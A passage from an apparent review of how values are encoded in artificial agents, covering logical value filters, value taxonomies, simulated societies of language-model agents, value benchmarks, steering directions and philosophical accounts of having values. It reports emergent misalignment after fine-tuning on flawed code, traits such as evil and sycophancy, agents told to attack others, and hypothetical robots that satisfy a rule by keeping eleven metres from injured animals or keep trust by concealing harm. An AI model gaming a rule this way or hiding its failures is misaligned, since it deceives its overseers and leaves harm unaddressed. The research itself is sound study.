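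A link to distress could affect what the robot attends to, what it remembers and how strongly it learns, whereas the label "dog left in pain" has no effect until the planner considers that outcome. But the engineer still chose the 0.8.

A robot that learns could set the strength itself. Sotala describes an AI system from DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it learned to give each screen a value, which was an estimate of the future game score. Without anyone labelling the screens, it represented those with similar values as close together, even when they looked different, and separated screens that looked alike but had different values. The learned values were therefore related to how the system represented its situation as well as to which move it chose. Since they were estimates of game scores, this is evidence about value in the reinforcement-learning sense,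 not about moral values.

Learning also doesn't remove the designer's influence, because the designer still chooses the rewards. If the robot is rewarded only for punctual deliveries, it may learn to feel distress about late parcels but not about injured dogs. Franklin and Ramamurthy hold that every autonomous agent needs some built-in motivations, which come from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. If coming from an outside source made a motivation a mere label, human motivations would be mere labels too.

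## Value profiles that select what an agent takes into account

In LIDA, a feeling makes the agent more or less likely to attend to part of a scene. In some logical models, values instead determine which statements about the world an agent can use at all. Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, began by observing that people argue from only some of the available facts and tend to choose those that agree with their values. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, extended the idea from arguments to actions.

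### The filter

In this model, a proposition is a statement such as "the dog is hurt", a value is an abstract concern such as freedom or security, and a weight is a position on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 3. Each agent has a profile, which gives each value *v* a weight *t*(*v*) for how important *v* is to the agent. The agent also has assessments, which give each value *v* and proposition *p* a weight *a*(*v*, *p*) for how good *p* is in terms of *v*, or "?" if *v* has no bearing on *p*.

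A proposition is acceptable if none of its assessments falls below the profile. The agent's accepted set is therefore

*K* = {*p* : there is no value *v* for which *a*(*v*, *p*) < *t*(*v*)}

The profile weight is the minimum a proposition must meet on a value, so the higher the weight, the fewer propositions pass. Wyner and colleagues give the example of someone who cares little about the taste of coffee and drinks whatever arrives, while someone who cares a great deal sends bad coffee back. A proposition that has nothing to do with a value is marked "?" for that value. A "?" never counts as lower than a weight, so the proposition cannot fail on that value.

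Which propositions an agent accepts depends only on how the two sets of weights compare. If the agent raised all its standards and all its assessments by one point, it would accept the same propositions. An observer who knew only which propositions it accepted could not tell how high its standards were or how generous its assessments were, much as choices alone could not separate *k* from *w*.

### Two robots and the injured dog

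Suppose robot A has a profile of 3 for animal care and 1 for punctuality, and robot B has the reverse. Both receive the same four propositions and assess them in the same way:

| Proposition | Animal care | Punctuality | A accepts it | B accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog lies hurt with no help coming | 1 | ? | no | yes |
| Help is on its way to the dog | 3 | ? | yes | yes |
| The parcel arrives late | ? | 1 | yes | no |
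| The parcel arrives on time | ? | 3 | yes | yes |

Wyner and colleagues use STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, to get from propositions to actions. STRIPS describes an action by what must be true or false beforehand and what the action makes true or false. In their version, an agent can take an action only if everything the action makes true is in the agent's accepted set. The agent's goals must also come from that set.

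At the start, the dog is hurt and no help is coming. A robot can stop to call a rescue service only in this situation, and if it does, help will be on its way and the parcel will arrive late. The only effect of driving on is that the parcel arrives on time. If both robots have the goal of getting help to the dog, A stops and calls. B accepts the goal but cannot make the parcel late, so it has no way to reach the goal and can only drive on.

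Wyner and colleagues describe the model as satisficing, meaning that results have to be good enough rather than the best possible. But the filter allows no trade-offs. A robot with the top weight for both values could not stop, because that would make the parcel late. It could drive on, because that adds nothing unacceptable and leaves the dog where it was. Wyner and colleagues see that agents can inherit bad situations in this way, and they add a stricter rule that an action must remove any unacceptable proposition among its preconditions. This does not help the dog either, because the dog is not among the preconditions of driving on.

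In the example, the planner kept a full record of the current situation, so A could respond to a hurt dog even though "the dog lies hurt" was missing from its accepted set. But Wyner and colleagues also say that the selected propositions can go into the knowledge base from which the agent constructs its actions. If A has only its accepted set to work with, it doesn't know about the dog and can't stop to help, even though it cares more about animals than B does. B still knows about the dog, but its concern for punctuality prevents it from acting, so neither robot helps.

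The only test is a short program that reproduces two abstract examples. Such limited testing is common in the field. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* examined 57 articles and found that the most frequent limitation was the computation a real environment would demand, followed by doubt about whether a framework would work outside its own examples.

### Values as properties and as goals

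Other designers use values to evaluate the agent's facts without changing those facts. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents values as a taxonomy, a graph that runs from abstract labels such as "fairness" down to properties that a computer can check. In a mutual-aid network, fairness might mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. That property would be a poor fit for a network of older people, many of whom need help but cannot volunteer. There, fairness might mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A machine can check behaviour using the properties alone, but the labels let a community discuss whether a property still expresses what its members meant.

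Each node also has an importance, for example from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for the highest importance. Osman and d'Inverno require a general concept's importance to be an average of the importance of the concepts directly below it. So if fairness has one node below it with an importance of 0.8, and the community adds another at 0.2, the importance of fairness drops to 0.5, even though nobody has come to care less about fairness.

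Osman and d'Inverno are trying the approach with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, to give feedback on how well medical decisions fit four bioethical values. The three doctors they consulted ranked justice first, followed by avoiding harm, autonomy and beneficence. The software would check a decision against the facts of a case, and the ranking would not change those facts.

Montes and colleagues want an agent to evaluate norms with the context-dependent goals that express its values. They define a norm as something that uses rewards and punishments to make some changes more likely than others. The delivery robot could assess the by-law against stopping on pavements by simulating a month of deliveries with and without it. Suppose 70% of injured animals get help without the by-law and 20% with it. A robot whose goal has a satisfaction threshold of 50% would object to the by-law,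 and one with a threshold of 10% would not. The robots would then have to agree on a norm, perhaps by voting or negotiating.

This threshold resembles the standard in Wyner and colleagues' profile, since in both models an agent that cares more about a value demands more. But when information shows that a value falls short, the agent in Montes and colleagues' design is prompted to act, while Wyner and colleagues' filter leaves that information out of the accepted set.

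### Judging other agents

An agent can also use its values to judge what others do. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes an agent that first forms beliefs and desires, then works out which actions are possible and which it desires. It uses moral values and rules to identify the moral actions, and a ranking of ethical principles to select the right actions. To judge another agent, it runs the same process and checks whether that agent's action is among the results.

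Cointe and colleagues use Robin Hood as an example. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person, and under his principles giving to Paul is the only right action, ahead of stealing from Prince John. When Little John gives to Peter instead, Robin judges him unethical. Cointe and colleagues call this blind judgment, because Robin knows nothing about Little John except what he did. Robin then judges the gift again using Little John's beliefs, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and finds it ethical. An agent can also use the other agent's moral rules or ethical principles, or use the other's beliefs, rules and principles together.

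Blind judgment is severe in this program, since Robin would also condemn Little John for doing nothing. But comparing the two judgments is useful because it shows that Robin and Little John agree about generosity but disagree about who is poor.

That diagnosis assumes that beliefs do not depend on values. Cointe and colleagues' agents form their beliefs before any moral value has an effect, and in the program the researchers entered the beliefs by hand. Suppose robot B drives past the dog because it took the dog for a sack. Robot A condemns B, then judges it again using B's beliefs and acquits it, since nobody has to stop for a sack. But if B mistook the dog for a sack because it gives animals so little weight, B's values have also shaped A's second judgment, and the acquittal is too generous. Perelman, a philosopher of law whom Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote, included "the interpretation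 and characterisation of facts" among the things people dispute when they disagree about a decision.

### Wishful thinking

Standard decision theory separates what an agent believes from what it wants. The expected value of a plan depends on how probable and how good its outcomes are, and *Evaluative Cognition* treats these as two separate ways circumstances can affect a plan. Faroldi (2021) similarly represents belief as a number between 0 and 1 for each proposition, and describes the usual approach to value as a ranking of outcomes or other objects.

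An agent whose values influence its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. Suppose that, based on the camera image, the brown shape is 60% likely to be a hurt dog. For a robot with *w* = 0.5, stopping is worth 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 4 = 2, so it stops. If the robot's aversion to animal pain lowers its estimate to 30%, stopping is worth −1, so it drives on and may leave a hurt dog without help.

People do reason this way. Hennicke's *Evaluating Kunda's (1990) Motivated Reasoning Theory* summarises the psychologist Ziva Kunda's account, in which emotional interests bias people towards self-serving conclusions that they then rationalise. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* reports that some researchers have found that even scientists sometimes assess evidence in ways that favour the conclusions they find exciting.

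The objection therefore does not count against the filter as a description of people. Zurek and Wyner set out to model motivated reasoning, and a good model of a bias should reproduce it. The filter may also describe ordinary legal practice. Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024) argue that judges' values can determine which arguments can be constructed, as well as which ones they accept. An advocate picks favourable facts on purpose and need not believe that the others are false. Opposing counsel can bring up the facts an advocate leaves out, but a delivery robot has no equivalent check if its filter leaves out the dog.

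### Choosing a question or choosing an answer

An agent with limited resources has to select what it reasons about. A single camera image supports thousands of propositions, such as how many bricks are in a wall or what colour a passing van is, and no robot can reason about them all. Wyner and colleagues point out that the belief-desire-intention model, a standard design for software agents, does not say how an agent selects the propositions it reasons about. Values are a sensible guide, provided that they determine only which questions the agent looks into and the agent answers those questions from the evidence.

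Decision theory already allows for this. Suppose two robots both think it 30% likely that the shape is a hurt dog. A closer look would settle the matter but reduce utility by 1, and stopping would reduce it by 4. The first robot has *w* = 0.5, so helping a hurt dog is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Stopping without looking is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, which is worse than driving on. Looking first, and stopping only for a hurt dog, is worth 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8, so the robot looks. The second robot has *w* = 0.1, so helping is worth 2 − 4 = −2. It would drive on whatever it saw, so looking would only reduce its utility by 1. The robots' values affect salience by determining which of them finds out whether the shape is a hurt dog, but both start from the same probability and would believe the same thing if they looked.

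An agent that chooses only which questions to ask can still bias the answers by choosing when to stop asking. Suppose a robot's camera misses 20% of hurt dogs. If the robot checks again after each unwelcome "hurt" report, makes at most three checks, and accepts the first "not hurt", it will miss 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of hurt dogs, assuming the errors are independent. This happens even though the robot doesn't alter any report. To avoid the bias, it would have to take all the reports into account or decide how many times to check before seeing any results.

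The filter fails this test when it selects beliefs. An agent that selects questions should take up both "the dog is hurt" and "the dog is unhurt", or neither. Suppose these beliefs score 1 and 3 for animal care, and a robot accepts only beliefs that score at least as high as its standard. With a standard of 1, it accepts both, so the question stays open. With a standard of 2 or 3, it accepts only "the dog is unhurt", so raising the robot's concern for animals decides the answer.

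The filter is also poor at saving effort. The number of bricks in the wall has no bearing on any of the robot's values, so it scores "?" and always passes. The robot therefore keeps the brick count and discards information about the dog, when a limited agent needs to do the opposite. A designer could fix this with the same components by scoring whole questions. The score might be the weight of the value multiplied by the difference between the best and worst answers. "Is the dog hurt?" would then score 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 for robot A and 2 for robot B, and the question about the bricks would score 0. With a cut-off of 4, only robot A would investigate, and it would get the answer from the camera.

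Wyner and colleagues could say that the accepted set was never meant to contain beliefs. They do not ask whether its propositions are true, and Wyner and Zurek call truth-conditions "not germane" in *On Legal Teleological Reasoning*, which presents an earlier version of the filter. The coffee example supports this reading, since someone who sends back a bad coffee knows that it is bad. If the set contains what the agent approves of, a caring robot can reject "the dog lies hurt" and still believe it. Morgan and Wyner (2026) have since used values to create goals, which they define as propositions the agent wishes to achieve.

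This reading removes the wishful thinking, but the profile then affects only what the agent tries to bring about, not what it perceives. The 2024 paper does not use this reading consistently. It describes the set as what the agent "wants" and elsewhere as "the belief set that the Agent uses for reasoning", but one set cannot safely serve as both the agent's goals and its beliefs.

### Misreading a value

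All these designs also need someone to write the values down. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that a machine can interpret any rule written in symbols in countless ways, including valid ones its designers would hate. They take the point from Wittgenstein, who held that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. Adding a second rule to explain the first does not help, because the second needs interpreting too.

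One example comes from American football. In the flying wedge, players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade this, but it was dangerous and left little room for skill, so the game's authorities banned it. They judged the tactic by values that the rules did not mention. People may not have known they held these values until the wedge threatened them.

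A value written in symbols can be misread, just as a rule can, so giving machines values instead of rules does not remove the problem. If the taxonomy expresses care for animals as "the robot calls for help whenever it passes within ten metres of an injured animal", the robot can comply by keeping eleven metres away. For the filter, someone has to decide what counts as hurt and that a hurt dog scores 1 for animal care.

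Badea and Artus still prefer values, partly because their vagueness leaves a machine room to improvise, and trainers can correct the results case by case. They also suggest values that depend on other people's opinions, such as being trusted, so that the machine does not need its own definition of honesty. This does not solve the problem, since a robot could keep people's trust by concealing the dogs it had passed. Their other precaution is more secure. They argue that the risk grows with a machine's power to affect the world, so designers should limit that power to what the machine's reasoning can handle. A robot that reports the dog to a human operator can do less damage with a misreading than one that treats the dog itself.

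They also divide a machine's mistakes into mistakes of intention, which concern its goals and limits, and instrumental mistakes, which concern facts. To study the first kind alone, they propose that engineers supply the facts by hand. But if values shape perception, a robot can get a fact wrong because of its values, and supplying the facts could hide this fault. The robot might stop every time an engineer types in "there is a hurt dog ahead", but still drive past hurt dogs in the street because it doesn't notice them.

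## Language-model agents given different values

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Unlike the logical models, it doesn't keep each value in a table that a designer fills in. An agent built on a language model reads a description of its situation and writes out what to do next. Designers give these agents values by adding an instruction to the prompt, training the model further, or changing the numbers inside the network while it runs.

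### Prompts, weights and directions

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The designer of the delivery robot could begin every prompt with "You care about the welfare of animals", followed by a description of the street. This doesn't change the model, so the instruction works only while it is in the prompt, and a later instruction can override it.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. A designer could train the model on thousands of examples of robots that stop for injured animals, and the effect would persist even when the prompt didn't mention values. But nobody can look up how much priority the trained model gives to animals. It may also have learned an unintended rule, such as stopping whenever the word "dog" appears.

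The third method uses activations, the long lists of numbers by which each layer of the network represents the text as it reads. Researchers can average the activations for answers that show concern for animals and subtract the average for answers that show none. The result is a direction **v**. They then add some of it to the activations **h** at each step:

**h**′ = **h** + *c***v**

A positive *c* strengthens the trait and a negative *c* weakens it.

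A prompt meets the definition of an agent-level parameter only if the same instruction is given in every situation. Trained weights persist, but they do not provide a single quantity to read or set. The number *c* is closest in form to θ because it is one adjustable quantity that can act on everything the model reads and writes, but its effect ends when the engineer stops adding the direction. A model that training had permanently moved along **v** would fit the definition best.

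With each method, the same network reads the description and chooses the action. A value could therefore affect both the perception function *f* and the choice function *g*, but experimenters have to test whether it does.

### Circles of concern

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Agents lose health points over time and regain them by collecting plants or hunting. Hunting yields more but usually needs several agents, and whoever strikes the last blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. Agents can also give health points away, rob, fight, send messages and have children.

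The prompt gives each agent one of four moral types, based on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of concern. Selfish agents care only about their own survival and reproduction. Kin-focused agents care about relatives, reciprocal agents also care about anyone who would care about them in return, and universal agents care about everyone. Children inherit their parent's type.

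At each step, an agent receives a list of plants, prey, other agents and recent events. It then updates a separate record for every agent it has dealt with. The record contains what the two have done to each other, the other agent's moral type, their relationship (such as family, ally or enemy) and a plan. The relationship entry is close to construal, since two agents may receive the same facts about a third and one may record it as an ally while the other records it as an enemy.

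Each run began with eight agents, two of each type. The figures show in how many runs a type still had living members at step 80:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first three settings, agents could see one another's moral types. When the types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents help everyone, so this mistake harmed them less. Zhou and colleagues conclude that moral judgement has a downside, and that universal agents do best when judging others is hard.

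The mechanism is plausible, but 20 runs are too few to establish it. Universal agents survived in four of the eight baseline runs and in all four runs with hidden types. If hiding the types made no difference, all four hidden-type runs would be among the eight survivals by chance about 14% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also cite the setting with less communication as support, but reciprocal agents survived more often there.

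To check that agents acted in character, the researchers had another model, GPT-5, infer each agent's type from its behaviour. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Rewording the prompts lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. Agents' types were harder to identify when the software around the model gave them less help in applying their moral instructions. Accuracy fell to 78% without the memory module and to 67% with a bare ReAct agent, which simply alternates between reasoning and acting.

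These accuracy figures measure behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues give no separate score for perception. The agents' records would be weak evidence of perception anyway, because the prompts determine much of their content. Agents have to check that their judgements are faithful to their moral type, and the template for sharing food specifies that a kin-focused agent's family is its only ally. An agent that records a stranger as "not an ally" may just be following the template. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual behaviour follows from instructions, and claim only that they did not prescribe the survival of each type.

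### Accepting or rejecting a value

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied Schwartz's ten values one at a time in a community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each day, an agent wrote a short "self-perception", exchanged messages, chose its actions and summarised the day. The prompts for the first three stages included the value instruction, so in this report's notation θ is an input to both *f* and *g*.

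The agents earn resources in three factories and need about one unit a day to survive. A factory with *n* workers runs at an efficiency of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))), and total capacity is 25 units. If the factories were equal and the 25 agents divided evenly between them, each agent would earn about 0.67 units a day and the community would shrink. If they merged the factories, each would earn almost exactly one. Agents can propose mergers, give resources away, create new agents or attack. A successful attack removes the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

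When every agent rejected benevolence or security, the population soon collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while rejecting tradition produced a brief boom. Zhang and colleagues also estimated a safety margin, the gap between the size at which the population settles and the size below which it tends to collapse. The margin was 19.0 residents with no value instruction, 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence, and 11.2 when half rejected power. Agents that rejected power objected so strongly to hierarchy that they had little incentive to expand the community.

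The environment explains some of this. Attacks reduce the population directly, so any instruction that encourages them will lower the main measure of success. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity makes cooperative values more important and that the results may not apply to richer communities.

The prompt for the "without benevolence" condition includes the sentence "You reject benevolence" and tells the agent to act with indifference to others' needs. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.48 for benevolence with no instruction, 5.93 when told to value it and 1.21 when told to reject it. The large effects of "removing" benevolence therefore come from agents told to reject it, and they do not show how an agent that had never had the value would act.

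Prompts also changed other values unpredictably. In Schwartz's circle, raising one value should raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. Zhang and colleagues counted how often this happened and got scores between 0.47 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call high, but the score would have been about 0.5 if the related values had moved up or down at random. The prompts reliably changed the target value, but there is little sign that they produced a human-like system of related values.

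### What the self-perceptions show

The published logs suggest that values affect how agents describe one another. An agent told to value power describes two residents with little cash as prime targets, while one told to value benevolence describes a neighbour as someone to strengthen a bond with. But these agents were in different situations, and Zhang and colleagues chose the extracts to illustrate behaviour. They measured the population, the community's resilience and seven kinds of behaviour, such as deception and betrayal, but not the content of the agents' self-perceptions.

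The self-perceptions also mix description with planning. "This resident has little cash" is a perception, but "I should attack this resident" is already a choice.

Text agents would make it easy to separate a value's effect on perception from its effect on choice. Experimenters could give two agents the same observation, one with the power instruction and one without, and ask only for a description. They could then swap the descriptions before either agent chose an action. Suppose agents with the instruction attack on 40% of days and agents without it on 10%. If an agent without the instruction attacks on 30% of days after reading the power agent's description, most of the effect passes through the description. If it still attacks on 10%, the value acts mainly on the choice. The descriptions would have to leave out all plans, or the agent reading them could copy the other agent's decision.

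### Learning a value from examples

The examples used to train a lasting value into a model may support more than one lesson. *Deep Value Benchmark* tests which lesson models take from a user's choices. In its examples, each value is always paired with an irrelevant feature, such as writing style. A user might consistently prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test then swaps the features, and the model predicts whether the user will choose the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

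The nine models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, and each did worse than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Seeing 5, 20 or 40 examples made almost no difference. The models followed the value most often when it was tradition, at 51%.

The benchmark gave models the examples in the prompt, without changing their weights, so it measures what already trained models infer from a user's behaviour. It covers models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, and newer models may do better.

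A prediction based on style is not clearly a mistake either, because the examples fit a user who cares about formality just as well as one who cares about avoiding harm. But when the researchers told the models to follow the deeper value, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

The instruction had little effect, which suggests that the models' difficulty is partly in detecting the value. A model that had detected the value but treated style as a better guide could have switched when told to. In a separate check, models matched options to values well once the researchers named the values. Formality therefore seems to be more salient to these models than harm avoidance, although the benchmark can't prove this because it records only choices.

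Changes to the weights can have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the trained model sometimes gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Training on code alone had changed a disposition that applied across many situations. A designer who trains for one value may therefore change others unintentionally.

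### Changing a direction inside the model

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions in a model's activations for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They prompted the model to display or avoid a trait, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases as the trait's direction. Adding the direction to the model's activations made its answers show more of the trait. Further training on data that encouraged a trait also shifted the model's activations along the matching direction, and the size of the shift predicted how strongly the trait appeared afterwards. Part of what training changes, then, is the model's usual position along these directions.

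Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to Schwartz's ten values. Their system adds a value's direction only when needed and only as strongly as necessary. They report that the target value held even when the prompt pushed the model the other way. A value that persists despite a contrary instruction is more plausibly a standing setting than a value that is itself just an instruction.

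Both experiments score each answer as a whole for how strongly it expresses a trait or value. If a steered model writes more kindly about a dog and also decides to help it, the score does not show whether the kinder description led to the decision.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the network estimates how badly hurt an animal is from the activations along a direction **d**, and that whether the robot stops depends on the activations along **u**. Adding *c***v** changes the activation along **d** by *c*(**d** · **v**) and the activation along **u** by *c*(**u** · **v**), where the dot product measures how far two directions overlap. If **v** overlaps only with **u**, the robot stops more readily but describes the dog as before. If **v** also overlaps with **d**, the network rates the dog as more badly hurt, and the robot's estimate of the vet's bill should rise too. Later layers of a real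 network combine activations in more complicated ways, so engineers would have to measure both effects.

Researchers could also add the direction only while the model reads the scene and stop before it chooses. If the choice still changed, the value might have acted through the model's reading of the scene. But the network keeps the altered activations in memory, so the part that makes the choice could be responding to the added direction itself. Asking the model to describe the scene as well would help distinguish these explanations.

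### The price of a life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked what language models value without any added instruction. They gave models pairs of outcomes, made them choose one, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ*ₓ* with variance σ*ₓ*², and

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

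Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 when the averages are equal. Larger models made more consistent choices, which a single set of utilities described better.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such exchange rates, they fitted a curve for each country that gives the utility of saving *N* people as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, saving one person in the country with the higher *b* has the same utility as saving e^(Δ*b*/*a*) people in the other, where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*.

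This ratio depends heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model responds to the number of people saved. If Δ*b* is 0.23 and *a* is 1, about 1.3 lives in one country balance one in the other. If *a* is 0.1, the same Δ*b* gives a ratio of ten to one. An extreme ratio may therefore mean that the model strongly favours one nationality, or that it has a slight preference and responds little to how many people are saved.

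Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that measurements of this kind depend on how researchers ask the question. When they let GPT-4o say it had no preference between lives in different countries, it mostly did. The ranking of nationalities seems to depend heavily on forcing the model to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They varied the language, phrasing and labels of the questions and found that the resulting utilities were highly correlated. They also argue that a model may deny a preference when asked directly and still show it across many choices. This is a fair point, since people do the same. But the outcomes they compared ranged widely, so the high correlation could come mostly from easy comparisons, such as a cure against a disaster. The utilities may still be unstable when both options save lives.

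Even a stable ranking would not show whether a model gives one group's lives less weight or represents those lives differently. The same is true of rankings from Moral Machine respondents.

### The same model in different frameworks

Most of these measurements come from questions that a model answers in a sentence or less. Deployed agents run in a framework, software that gives the model tools, memory and standing instructions. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested values in this setting, using 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them, and psychologists reviewed the tasks and scoring rules. The study produced more than 60,000 runs. It tested 14 models in a plain ReAct framework, but only three of them (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) in all four frameworks (ReAct, Codex, Claude Code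 and OpenClaw).

The scoring rules distinguish what an agent attends to, how it construes the evidence and what it does, which are close to salience, construal and choice. For each value, a judge model gives every item on a list 0, 1 or 2 points, and the weighted total becomes a score out of 10. Because this total combines the three layers, agents that behave differently can get the same score. If each layer has one item and all items have equal weight, an agent that scores 2 for attention, 1 for construal and 0 for action gets 5. An agent that scores 0, 1 and 2 also gets 5, although it acted on the value without attending to the relevant evidence. A separate total for each layer would provide some of the evidence that studies of prompted values lack.

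In the plain framework, the 14 models had similar profiles. On a set of five moral concerns, loyalty averaged 8.0, care 6.4, fairness 6.1, authority 5.3 and purity 5.0. Some models differed, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored 3.5 for care and 7.9 for purity. In another set of 14 values, privacy ranked last or second to last for 13 of the 14 models. The similarity may come from similar training or from the tasks. If the loyal course is usually also the simplest way to finish a job, every competent agent will score high on loyalty.

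Dong and colleagues then compared models answering multiple-choice questions with the same models acting as agents on matched items, and found markedly different value priorities in the two settings. They also offer a theorem that agent values and model values are not identical, but this adds little. It proves that the two always agree only if answering and acting turn the model's dispositions into behaviour in exactly the same way, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

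Changing the framework also had large effects. The gap between a model's highest and lowest scores for the same value across frameworks exceeded 1 point in 74% of cases and 2 points in 26%. Kimi K2.5 scored 3.5 for purity in Claude Code and 7.0 in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of ten values in the plain framework and second in OpenClaw.

Dong and colleagues overstate the size of these shifts when they call them comparable to the differences between model families. They compare shifts in single values with differences between models' average scores, and averaging hides differences that cancel out. On purity alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.4 and Grok 4.20 scored 3.3 in the same framework, so the model still matters a great deal.

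### Prompts and skills

Dong and colleagues also tried to give three models a new ranking of the five moral concerns, chosen to differ as much as possible from each model's usual one. With an ordinary prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 of the five in the intended position. A random ranking would get one right on average, so the prompt did little better than chance. With a "skill", a set of instructions that the framework supplies to the agent, the models averaged 3.7. GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole target ranking.

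The comparison favours skills, because Dong and colleagues used the best of three frameworks for each model's skill result but tested prompts only in the plain framework. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the framework. Even so, the weak effect of prompts contrasts with the large changes in Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire scores. A model can answer an explicit question about a value by repeating its instruction, but in an agent task it has to recognise that the value is at stake, and it may fail to.

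### Whose parameter is it?

If a model had one setting for each value and each framework simply added or subtracted something, an agent's score would be

*V* = *a*(model) + *b*(framework)

Moving from the plain framework to Codex changed the models' scores by different amounts. On closed-mindedness, one of many traits in the benchmark that are not moral values, GPT-5.4's score fell from 6.0 to 3.3, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 4.2 to 7.7. An engineer therefore could not measure a model once and apply a fixed correction for each framework.

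This is a serious problem for the idea that a value is one number inside the model, but a less serious one for agent-level parameters in general. The agent in these experiments is the whole system of model, framework and standing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have one stable set of values in OpenClaw and a different one in Claude Code. On this view, θ belongs to the whole system, so changing the framework creates a different agent.

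That answer would be empty if any change in behaviour could count as a change of agent. Researchers could test it by keeping the whole system fixed, randomly splitting the tasks for each value in half and comparing the scores. If scores on one half predict scores on the other, and the halves differ much less than the frameworks do, then the scores measure something stable about the system. If the halves differ as much as the frameworks do, the scores mainly reflect which tasks the agent was given.

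## Encoding a value and having one

An agent with stable scores may still only encode a value, meaning that it contains a representation of the value that someone can read out or use in a computation. An agent has a value when that value matters to it, and philosophers disagree about what this requires.

A database can contain the sentence "cruelty is wrong". A simple robot works like a thermostat, with a dial for care that sets *w*, its weight on animal pain. At 0.5, the robot stops for the injured dog. Ann also stops for the dog. She heard it whimper before she saw it, she still worries about it in the evening, and she is angry with a neighbour who walked past. Most people would say that Ann has a value and the database merely encodes one, but the robot is harder to classify.

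Much of the literature is about whether machines can be moral agents, able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. This is a slightly different question from whether they can have values. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that toddlers are moral agents, because they lack moral concepts, but a toddler who comforts a hurt dog may well care about the dog. So an argument that machines cannot be moral agents doesn't by itself show that they cannot have values.

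### Function

The simplest account is that an agent has a value if a representation of that value reliably guides its choices. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert defend a version of this account against the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who holds that technology is neutral. Pitt defines a value as the endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. By this definition, a bridge has no values because it can't endorse anything or be motivated to act. Swoboda and Lauwaert accept the definition but argue that artificial agents satisfy it, because they have goals and act to reach them.

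A machine can behave well without encoding a value. A cash machine, for example, contains no model of honesty that ranks its options. An agent with an "artificial conscience" does contain a moral model that affects how it ranks its options. In experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, agents played 134 text adventure games, and a language model trained on people's moral judgements scored each available action for immorality. The higher the score, the less reward the agent expected from the action. Agents with this conscience behaved better than those without it in 10 of 13 categories of wrongdoing, and worse in the other three, which were deception, betrayal and trespassing.

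The function account explains why the database doesn't have a value, since the database doesn't choose anything. But its standard for endorsement seems too weak. If having a goal is enough, then a thermostat set to 20 degrees endorses that temperature. Also, the agent with the conscience still aims to collect achievements in the game, some of which require cruelty, and the conscience only makes cruel actions less attractive. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) raises a related doubt about language models. It maintains that they simulate moral behaviour without understanding it, but recommends judging them by whether their answers fall within the range of ethically defensible human responses.

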